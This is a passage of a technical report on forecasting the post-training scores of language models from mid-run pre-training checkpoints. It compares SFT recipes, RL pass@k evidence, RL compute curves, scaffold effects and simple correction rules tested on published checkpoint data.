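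A shortfall measured with one recipe doesn't carry over to another. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model on 70,000 SFT examples, and it scored 37.47%. The shortfall from that score is about 32 points, compared with 8 under the other team's recipe. Both teams could fairly call their SFT light, so anyone reporting a correction has to specify the exact recipe.

Singhal and colleagues varied the length of SFT but not the type of data. Short SFT used 33 billion tokens and full SFT used 100 billion, which was close to the point where further training stopped helping. Even the short version was about five times as large as the 801-30B mix. The table shows how much midtraining improved the scores of two Nemotron 3.5 models when followed by short or full SFT. Lightning had 100 billion tokens of midtraining and Super had 280 billion.

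| Model | Test | Midtraining gain after short SFT | Midtraining gain after full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | SWE-bench Verified | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Lightning | SWE-bench Multilingual | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Lightning | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | −2.0 | +2.2 |
| Super | SWE-bench Verified | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Super | SWE-bench Multilingual | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Super | SWE-bench Pro | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Super | DeepSWE | +6.0 | +4.0 |
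| Super | BrowseComp | +3.0 | +3.0 |

From the Lightning results, Singhal and colleagues concluded that a team can test a midtraining recipe cheaply with the short version, because the gains it reveals persist when SFT runs to its full length. This held for the three gains of at least 3 points after short SFT, which were all still at least 3 points after full SFT. The other five differences were weak evidence of the final result, and three of them changed sign. Each comparison is a single run, so a difference of one or two points may be noise.

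The size of a gain is much less reliable than its direction. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Lightning's gain from midtraining shrank from 8.2 points to 3.7 with longer SFT, which raised the version without midtraining from 48.6 to 55.9 but the midtrained one only from 56.8 to 59.6. The extra SFT seems to have taught some of what midtraining had already taught. So a light recipe can exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints if the full recipe would teach the weaker one what it lacks.

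A short recipe can miss more on harder tests. For Super without midtraining, full SFT raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 71.3 to 72.9, but it nearly doubled the score on the much harder DeepSWE, from 6.4 to 11.7. But longer SFT lowered BrowseComp scores for all three versions of Super, by 2.4 to 3.2 points. Singhal and colleagues warn that a very long SFT stage can reduce how much the model later gains from reinforcement learning, so the checkpoint with the highest post-SFT score doesn't necessarily have the most potential.

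### Earlier experiments on intermediate checkpoints

Two research groups published experiments of this kind in 2024, on much smaller models. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. In the single-task experiments, they used 6,000 examples per task and tested each checkpoint with and without the fine-tuning.

The tasks fell into two groups. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the base model improved during pre-training and fine-tuning added nothing, even at early checkpoints. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model never improved, but fine-tuning raised the score at every checkpoint, and the fine-tuned score was higher at later checkpoints. Pre-training had been making the model better at MNLI, or at least better at learning it, while the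 base score stayed flat. The 801-30B run showed the same pattern, but here the researchers used the same test before and after fine-tuning.

Sun and Dredze also found a risk in narrow fine-tuning. When they trained checkpoints on a classification task and tested them on writing tasks, such as summaries, scores were on average 61% lower than the base model's. Training on writing tasks barely affected classification. A team that fine-tunes a checkpoint on short answers could therefore wrongly conclude that it can't do longer work. Sun and Dredze had the resources to run checkpoint experiments only on the smallest model, and they didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models.

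Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to predict when an ability would appear in a stronger base model. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did meaningfully better than chance on four tests when given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the task made accuracy start to rise at a weaker checkpoint, and more examples moved that point earlier still. They described this with two formulas:

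accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the pre-training loss, B is the score at the floor, E is the loss at which accuracy begins to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the remaining letters are fitted numbers. The researchers fine-tuned the small checkpoints on various amounts of data and fitted the curve. They then extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict the loss at which a base model will start to do the task without any fine-tuning.

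On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made it. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the turning point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on the other two tests they needed about half. For a model of fixed size, a quarter of the compute is roughly a quarter of the run, which would be early enough to be useful. But the predictions can be unstable: on GSM8K, one narrowly missed the 0.1 limit even though predictions with earlier and later cutoffs met it.

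Models of different sizes scored similarly after fine-tuning if their pre-training loss was the same, so a partly trained large model behaved much like a smaller finished one. This finding supports using mid-run checkpoints in general. Snell and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for models with a different design or type of training. It could also fail in current runs, because the data mixture changes late in training.

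They also tried a harder case with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, none of which solved more than 0.16% of the APPS programming problems without fine-tuning. The method predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because Meta never trained a model of that size on the same data.

### Giving every model the same preparation

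Light fine-tuning can also correct for the fact that some base models have trained on more data relevant to the test than others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models. Those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before testing removed this advantage, because the older models gained far more from it.

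This is probably because developers had started adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pre-training. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had beaten the older ones. When they then fine-tuned both copies and originals on the task data, the difference disappeared. On ARC and HellaSwag, they found no sign of an advantage for newer models in the cloze format, but one appeared when they rewrote the same questions with answer letters. So the newer models were better at multiple choice and had probably not just memorised test questions.

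The same thing can happen within a single run. A base score may jump when question-and-answer text enters the training data, because the model is learning the test's format. In the 801-30B run, the developers raised the share of such text to 10% after 7 trillion tokens and added more books and papers. The base average rose from 60.76 to 64.05 within about half a trillion tokens. The post-SFT average also rose, from 66.83 to 69.62, even though the later checkpoint had one epoch of SFT instead of two. Since both checkpoints had been trained to answer questions during SFT, the new data had probably done more than teach the format.

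The 801-30B developers also gave the same SFT to five other base models, with these results on two tests:

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, base | MMLU-Pro, after SFT | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 98.4 |
| 801-30B | 68.4 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 98.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 69.1 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.2 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 96.4 |
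| Nemotron-3-Nano | 59.3 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 96.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.6 | 72.6 | 36.2 | 84.8 |

After SFT, the gap between the best and worst model on MMLU-Pro fell from 26 points to under 10. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 32 points, which is too much to be new knowledge from a mix of maths, science and code. Most of the base models answered without examples in the prompt, and this probably lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's base score. Adding a constant to the base scores would have carried that error into the forecast. On MATH-500, five of the six models score above 96% after SFT, so the test can no longer separate them.

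In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 tests, fine-tuning every model separately for each test. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between the tests' rankings of the models (Kendall's τ) from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. A base model's perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted its scores afterwards, which helps to explain why loss can be a reasonable input to a correction when raw test scores are poor ones. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for long agentic tasks.

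Such fine-tuning needs suitable data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 training examples for multiple choice and 600,000 for maths, and found that small amounts of data didn't fully remove the differences. For many tests of dangerous abilities, no comparable training set exists, or the developer has good reason not to make one.

### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

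The flat base scores discussed so far hid progress, but they could also hide damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) describes what it calls catastrophic overtraining. After very long pre-training, a model can become more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning destroys more of what it has learned. The fine-tuned model may then do worse than a fine-tuned earlier checkpoint, even though the base model kept improving.

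Limiting how far the weights can move during fine-tuning helps only in some cases. Springer and colleagues suggest that mixing old pre-training data into the fine-tuning data might help more. They expect the problem to grow as developers train small models, which are cheaper to run, for longer.

The base-to-post-trained gap can therefore shrink late in a run, and a correction fitted to earlier checkpoints would then predict too high a score. Fine-tuning a few checkpoints is the most direct way to check whether the gap is shrinking. The 801-30B run shows no sign of this effect, since the last of its 23 checkpoints had the highest post-SFT score.

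This result may not hold for the finished model, because all 23 checkpoints came from before the developers lowered the pre-training learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), a follow-up, connects the effect to the learning rate, so a checkpoint may take fine-tuning well at that stage and less well after the rate has fallen. If post-SFT scores start to drop, the team should repeat the SFT with a smaller learning rate before blaming the pre-training, because the fixed recipe may have become too strong for the later checkpoints.

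### Whether fine-tuning teaches the ability

One objection is that a tuned copy is a different model, so if it learned the task during SFT, its score is weak evidence about the checkpoint. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning in their own experiments speeds up a change that would have happened later or brings out an ability already there.

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning an early checkpoint clearly comes from ability the model already had. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares easier and harder ways of testing checkpoints of OLMo 7B, without any fine-tuning. For example, the model improved at choosing the answer to an analogy earlier in training than at writing it. SFT that teaches a model to handle the harder format will recover some of that hidden ability. The experiment with the opening "Okay" also suggests that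 tests can miss existing ability, since it raised MATH-500 accuracy by 36 points without changing any weights.

But SFT can also teach a checkpoint new material. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, adding more examples kept moving the turning point to weaker models, and scores in the 801-30B learning curves were still rising after thousands of steps. A 6-billion-token mix is large enough to contain a lot of mathematics that a checkpoint hasn't seen.

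A forecast of the released model's score often doesn't need to separate what the checkpoint already knew from what the brief fine-tuning taught it. If the full post-training will include similar data, it will teach the same things, and the forecast should count them. The distinction matters even less for choosing between checkpoints. When two checkpoints have had identical SFT, a reliable difference between them must come from pre-training. The later one may know more or only learn faster, but either is useful to a team that is about to post-train it.

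The objection has more force in three situations:

- The SFT examples resemble the test more closely than the later post-training will. The tuned score may then be higher than the released model's.
- The SFT mix leaves out the ability in question. A checkpoint that has practised school maths and ordinary programming may still fail at a cyberattack, and later training on cybersecurity tasks could change that. The low score would be weak evidence of safety.
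- The developer wants to know what the checkpoint can do today, for example to decide how to guard its weights. If a thief would need the same SFT data to get the same result, the difficulty of obtaining those data is part of the answer. If a few hundred ordinary examples are enough, the developer should treat the ability as already present.

A team can estimate how much a model learned from SFT by fine-tuning a weaker model, such as a much earlier checkpoint, in the same way. If the weaker model reaches nearly the same score, the SFT probably accounts for most of it. The SWE-bench Pro comparison amounts to such a test. The same fine-tuning took Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8.76 and 801-30B to 43.37, so the SFT data alone can't account for most of 801-30B's score. The timing supports this, since 801-30B had already reached 26.95 after 30 steps. The most likely source of the difference is the large collection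 of agent records in its pre-training data. 801-30B gained the other 16 points over the next 1,900 steps, and it probably did learn some of those from the SFT.

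## Allowing for reinforcement learning, tools and inference-time compute

A team can often try its SFT examples on a checkpoint while pre-training is still running. The gain from reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to predict because it depends on how much the developer will spend and often on a recipe that nobody has written yet. Scaffolds and inference-time compute add to the uncertainty, since people keep changing both after a model's release.

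DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early example. DeepSeek trained it with RL directly on a base model, without SFT, and reported in January 2025 that this raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. A correction fitted to GPT-4, whose exam average rose by only 0.3 points after post-training, would have predicted almost none of these gains.

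*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The training recipe can matter as much as the amount of compute; in the paper's experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling on a set of maths problems from 52% to 61%.

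### Whether RL adds ability or only reliability

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has some ability to solve it, and RL might only make it succeed more consistently. If so, giving a checkpoint many attempts should show what the post-trained model will be able to do.

The main evidence for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the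 one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

The base models' prompts had no worked examples, which probably lowered their scores, so the result is stronger than it may look. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Guessing becomes a bigger worry with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

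Later experiments found a similar pattern elsewhere. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after RL. The original model solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL versions clearly led on factual questions up to 64 attempts, but their lead had narrowed by 256. RL seems to have made facts easier to recall without adding many new ones.

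Even if RL never took a model beyond what its base model could do, other parts of post-training could. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and it beat its base model however many attempts both were given. Many current SFT mixes contain such reasoning, so a checkpoint's results over repeated attempts are not an upper limit on what the released model will be able to do.

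### Problems that the original model never solved

Other studies found that RL enabled models to solve problems they had seemed unable to solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no complete solution to any puzzle in one family, with 128 attempts at each. After RL in stages on 742 puzzles of the same kind, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. A forecast that treated pass@128 as an upper limit would have been zero. This is one narrow family of tasks, and the training targeted it directly, but a developer could train on simulated cyberattacks in the same way.

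Longer training may help RL take a model beyond its base abilities. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues credit it with uncovering solution strategies beyond the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports raising both pass@1 and pass@256 on several base models by giving them guidance from a stronger model, before RL, on problems near or beyond their limits. Because the stronger model helped, that improvement isn't evidence of what RL can do alone.

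The most relevant experiment for mid-run scores is in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), which applied RL to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. When SFT came first, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore depend partly on what comes before RL, although they also found it in base models without SFT.

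RL on very early checkpoints was also unreliable. On checkpoints taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs never improved, even though they differed from the others only in random seed. Bansal and colleagues left those runs out of their main figures. A developer who tried RL once on an early checkpoint could conclude that it doesn't work, even if a second run would have worked well.

For agents, the evidence leans towards RL adding new abilities, but the effects are small. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each of 300 tasks, with up to five rounds of search on the 200 tasks that allowed it. The model solved 243 tasks at least once before RL and 251 after. After RL, it solved ten search tasks it had previously failed and failed two it had previously solved. Chance alone would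 produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. On the 100 maths problems without search, it gained three and lost three. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence about a true base model.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how both sides can be right. RL on maths problems lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 but raised it from 34.0% to 51.0% on BoxNet, a planning task the model had rarely solved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. The paper's explanation is that pass@N depends mostly on problems with a success rate near one in N. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in 5,000 to one in 500, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 87%. That would look like a new ability,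 though the model could already find the solution. If RL discourages the only strategy that works on a problem, the model no longer solves it within the allowed attempts.

The researchers also grouped the models' answers by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. Because the comparison used only 16 base-model answers, some of those strategies were probably rare rather than new.

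*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests measuring, before RL, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If complete solutions sometimes appear, RL can make them common. If the model can do every step but never combines them, RL may have no successes to learn from. In Qu's experiments on small models, some checkpoints that had mastered every step gained nothing from RL, but a modest amount of training on combined steps made large gains possible. Two checkpoints that both score zero could therefore respond very differently to the same RL, even if their SFT differed only slightly.

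### Testing pass@k as a forecast

If RL mainly makes occasional successes reliable, a simple correction would be to use a base model's pass@k as the forecast of its post-trained pass@1. Qin and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified results provide a quick test with k = 8. The forecast was 7 points too high for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had a base pass@8 of 56.2% and scored 49.4% after post-training, and 15 points too low for MiMo-V2.5, which had a base pass@8 of 59.4% and scored 74.0%. Yu and colleagues report a higher score of 69.2% for the post-trained Qwen model, which would make the forecast too low for both models.

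The Qwen model's pass@8 falls well short of 1 − (1 − 0.34)⁸, or about 96%, because its 34% average, like MiMo-V2.5's, covers both easy and hard bugs. The right formula averages over them:

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Here pᵢ is the success rate on bug i. The Qwen model fixed 13% of the bugs in all eight runs and 44% in none. On the remaining 43%, it succeeded in about half of its runs. Extra attempts help mainly with these bugs, and the average score alone doesn't show how many there are.

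Eight may be the wrong number of attempts. To check, we can fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for how success rates vary across tasks, to each model's scores at one and eight attempts. We can then estimate how many attempts the base model would need to match the post-trained model's score at one attempt.

| Model | Base pass@1 | Base pass@8 | Post-trained pass@1 | Base attempts needed to match |
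|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qin and colleagues' post-trained score | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% | about 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Yu and colleagues' post-trained score | 34.2% | 56.2% | 69.2% | about 50 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% | about 70 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 52.0% | about 300 |

The figures above eight are extrapolations and could be far off. The fitted curve does pass one check. It predicts that the Qwen model would fix 15% of the bugs in every one of its eight runs, close to the actual 13%. But no single k comes close to working for all the models, and the weakest base model needs the most attempts. Picking k to fit a post-trained score requires already having that score, so the rule couldn't be used to predict it.

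Even on maths, where the theory behind using a base model's pass@k as a forecast has most support, a large k can instead greatly overestimate pass@1 after RL. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six RL algorithms, and on a test of competition problems every version's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Pass@k seems more useful for ranking. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends using pass@k at large k, measured after SFT, to choose which version to train with RL, because the version with the best one-attempt score may not gain the most. For an agentic test, that means fine-tuning each checkpoint and running every task many times, which takes a lot of compute but much less than full RL on every checkpoint.

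Success rates are less helpful for predicting which problems will improve. In Duan's maths study, a starting model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 or 0.29 with the gain on problems it rarely solved, while the success rate of a larger model from the same family had a correlation of 0.52 or 0.45. A developer who has post-trained a larger or older model from the same family may learn more from that model's results than from hundreds of extra attempts by the checkpoint.

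### How scores grow with RL compute

Once RL has started, its progress can be fairly regular. Khatri and colleagues describe it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the score at 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

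That is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the recipe stayed fixed. The curve extended to two to three times the compute used to fit it, while compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Also, with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

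In a harder test, Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to 200 steps of RL and then continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions held on maths but were less reliable on programming and planning. A straight line in the logarithm of compute did better than the S-shaped curve for the model trained only on maths, but worse for the one trained on maths and programming.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. A team fits a straight line around the halfway point, where the slope is steepest.

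| RL compute, relative to the halfway point | S-shaped curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 times | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 times | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 times | 59.6% | 86.1% |

The two forecasts differ by less than the noise in most tests at twice the compute, but by 26 points at a hundred times the compute. Doubling the compute is therefore a weak test of a forecast that has to cover a new generation of RL.

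A mid-run forecast faces the further problem that RL hasn't started, so there is no curve to extend. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* offers a way to estimate one from the checkpoint itself. Its main experiments, on small models that play chess, led to this formula:

score after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the RL compute. f is the expected score at a reference budget C_ref, and g is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. Models with lower loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 at the smallest reference budget to 0.99 at the largest. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during RL.

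Surprisingly, the loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores after SFT alone. RL may remove differences in format and habit that make post-SFT scores noisy. The pattern also appeared in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter maths model, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Before post-training, each checkpoint was trained on an extra 5 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, so a mid-run checkpoint without this step might not fit the same line.

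This is the most promising result so far for correcting mid-run scores for RL. But the RL budgets in the chess experiments reached only about 10²⁰ operations, and all the models shared one recipe. For a larger model, a short RL run on a checkpoint could show the local slope but not the ceiling. Most of the chess runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so the researchers fitted a straight line.

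Pre-training data can also change the gain from RL. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, adding 10 billion maths-rich tokens increased the gain on competition problems. Quadrupling the number of parameters raised scores before and after RL but barely changed the gain. A slope measured before a developer changes the data mixture may be too low afterwards.

### More attempts and longer runs

In Qin and colleagues' tests, allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model's score from 26.7% to 44.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 26.3% to 43.0% on BrowseComp-Plus. These gains count only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer with good tests can do that, and so can an attacker who sees whether a break-in succeeded, but a patient given eight different diagnoses can't tell which one is right.

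Repeated attempts and RL produce some of the same improvement, so adding both gains to a base score can count that improvement twice. In the larger chess models, RL raised pass@1 substantially but left pass@16 almost unchanged. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which a base model, without further training, matched or beat RL when sampling favoured its more likely answers. But the gains don't always overlap. On BoxNet, 1,024 attempts added 30 points to the base model's score, and RL added 6 points to its single-attempt score. The two together added 47 points, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

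Developers have to plan for longer reasoning during RL. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the score rose more slowly at first but ended higher. In a short pilot run, the smaller limit would have looked better, and a forecast based on that run would have been too low.

For agents, the gain from RL also depends on the number of turns allowed. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that when agents had enough turns, the RL versions beat the original models at every number of attempts tested. With few turns, the advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed.

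To find out why, they put the original and RL versions of one model into identical situations and compared their next actions. The RL version chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of situations in a grid game called FrozenLake. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The RL version also recovered more often, completing 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. RL had mostly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

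A tight turn limit can therefore hide much of what RL has added. If a developer plans to let the finished agent work for hundreds of turns, a gap measured with a limit of 30 turns will probably be too small. Zhu and colleagues reduced the dependence on turns by varying the limit during training, so the size of the effect will also depend on the training recipe.

### How much the scaffold changes the score

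METR's scaffold work in 2024 added eight points to GPT-4's score, and recent differences between ordinary scaffolds can be as large. Switching between SWE-agent and OpenHands changed the SWE-bench Verified scores of Qin and colleagues' six base models by 4.3 points on average. For one of Singhal and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the difference between scaffolds was almost 18 points.

Qwen3.5-9B's 11-point gain in OpenHands looks more like better reliability than new ability. The number of bugs it fixed in all eight runs rose from 16 to 51, while the share it fixed at least once rose only from 46.6% to 55.4%. RL has a similar effect on many tasks, so some of a good scaffold's benefit to a checkpoint may disappear once the model has learned the same habits through RL. Tests on base models can't establish how much a scaffold will affect the finished model. The MiMo-V2.5 base model performed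 almost the same in two scaffolds, but its post-trained version might be more sensitive to a third.

A developer can at least measure the current effect of scaffolding by lightly fine-tuning the checkpoint and running it in several scaffolds. It can then use the score from the scaffold it will ship for a product forecast, and the highest score for a safety forecast.

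## Fitting a correction and testing whether it holds

To fit a correction, a team needs pairs of scores for the same checkpoint or model, one from the base version and one from after the relevant post-training. Most teams have only a few such pairs. A rule with many adjustable numbers can match all of them and still fail on the next checkpoint, so it makes sense to start with the simplest rule and move to a more complicated one only if it predicts new data better.

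### Five kinds of rule

In the table, b is the base score and y is the predicted post-trained score.

| Rule | Form | Data it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of points | y = b + d | One pair | Every checkpoint gains the same number of points |
| Fixed shift in log-odds | log-odds of y = log-odds of b + δ | One pair, with neither score near 0% or 100% | Post-training always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor |
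| Line through earlier checkpoints | y = a + kb | Several post-trained checkpoints from the same run | The relation continues beyond the scores used to fit it |
| Fit to earlier or smaller models | y = f(b, loss, compute) | Pairs from several models with the same post-training | The new model responds to the recipe as the old ones did |
| Separate rule for each benchmark | Any of the above, with its own numbers for each test | Pairs on every test | There are enough pairs per test to pin the numbers down |

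The first two rules can each be fitted to one pair, but testing them takes at least one more. A line passes exactly through any two pairs, so testing it takes at least three. The fixed offset is a special case of the line, with k equal to 1. If k is greater than 1, checkpoints with higher base scores gain more from post-training.

It is hard to avoid fitting a separate correction for each benchmark, because post-training raises some scores much more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' official base models with their fitted curve of attainable scores against pre-training compute. The base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on competition maths and instruction following. A single correction fitted to the average of these tests would be too large for MMLU-Pro and too small for the other two.

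### A fixed offset in the 801-30B run

The 23 fine-tuned checkpoints in *No Second Run* allow a direct test of the simpler rules. At step 63,000 (about 2 trillion tokens), the base average was 58.74 and the post-SFT average was 62.22, a difference of 3.48. Adding that difference as a fixed offset to the base average of 60.76 at step 210,000 predicts a post-SFT average of 64.2. The difference had grown to 6.07 by then, so the actual average was 66.8, 2.6 points above the prediction.

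The two averages come from different test suites, so the fitted offset only converts one number to the other and doesn't measure a gap in ability. Such a conversion can still be useful if it stays the same, but this one changed.

One early checkpoint is too little data to support a rule well, so this test fits each rule to several. The first 13 checkpoints had two epochs of SFT and the last 10 had one, so the two groups need separate fits. In the earlier group, the test fits each rule to the first seven checkpoints and predicts the other six. In the later group, it fits each rule to five and predicts the other five. For comparison, the test also includes two rules that ignore the base score. One is a curve that rises with the logarithm of the step number, and the other repeats the last known post-SFT score.

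| Rule | Average error, earlier group | Predictions too low | Average error, later group | Predictions too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of points | 0.96 | 6 of 6 | 1.35 | 5 of 5 |
| Fixed shift in log-odds | 1.03 | 6 of 6 | 1.37 | 5 of 5 |
| Line on base score | 0.70 | 5 of 6 | 1.24 | 5 of 5 |
| Curve in log of steps | 0.43 | 2 of 6 | 1.52 | 0 of 5 |
| Repeat the last post-SFT score | 1.52 | 6 of 6 | 0.54 | 5 of 5 |

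An average error of about one point is large here because the post-SFT score rose by only 1.49 points over the six checkpoints to be predicted in the earlier group. The fixed offset was too low all 11 times. Using log-odds made almost no difference, as expected for scores between 59% and 73%.

The best and worst rules in the earlier group swapped places in the later one, so a team that chose its rule using the earlier group would have picked the worst one for the later group. In the earlier group, the step curve's error of 0.43 was close to the scatter of the post-SFT scores, so there was little left to improve. In the later group it overshot, probably because it was fitted to the quick gains that followed the change of data at 7 trillion tokens.

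A rule fitted before the data change works even worse after it. The step curve from the earlier group, extended to step 345,000, predicts a score of 69.6, but the actual score was 72.9. The later checkpoint also had less SFT, which should have lowered its score.

### One shift for several models

The next test is whether a shift learned from one model fits another. In Qin and colleagues' two pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the base scores were only 3.5 points apart, but post-training raised the log-odds by 0.63 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and by 1.55 for MiMo-V2.5. The Qwen shift therefore underpredicts MiMo-V2.5's score by 21 points, and the MiMo shift predicts 71% for the Qwen model, about 22 points above its measured 49.4%.

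This is weaker evidence against a common shift than it seems, because each shift mixes post-training with a change of test protocol, and the post-trained Qwen score is in doubt. If that score is the 69.2% that Yu and colleagues list, the Qwen gain is 1.46 and the MiMo shift is off by less than two points. Two pairs are too few to tell whether the rule fails or a measurement is wrong.

Qin and colleagues' small SFT experiment is cleaner because all four models had the same training and change of protocol. The gains in log-odds were 1.12 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.10 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 0.15 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.14 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. No single shift comes close to fitting all four. A line fits better, but still not well. When fitted to the other three models, it predicts 29.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 24.6%.

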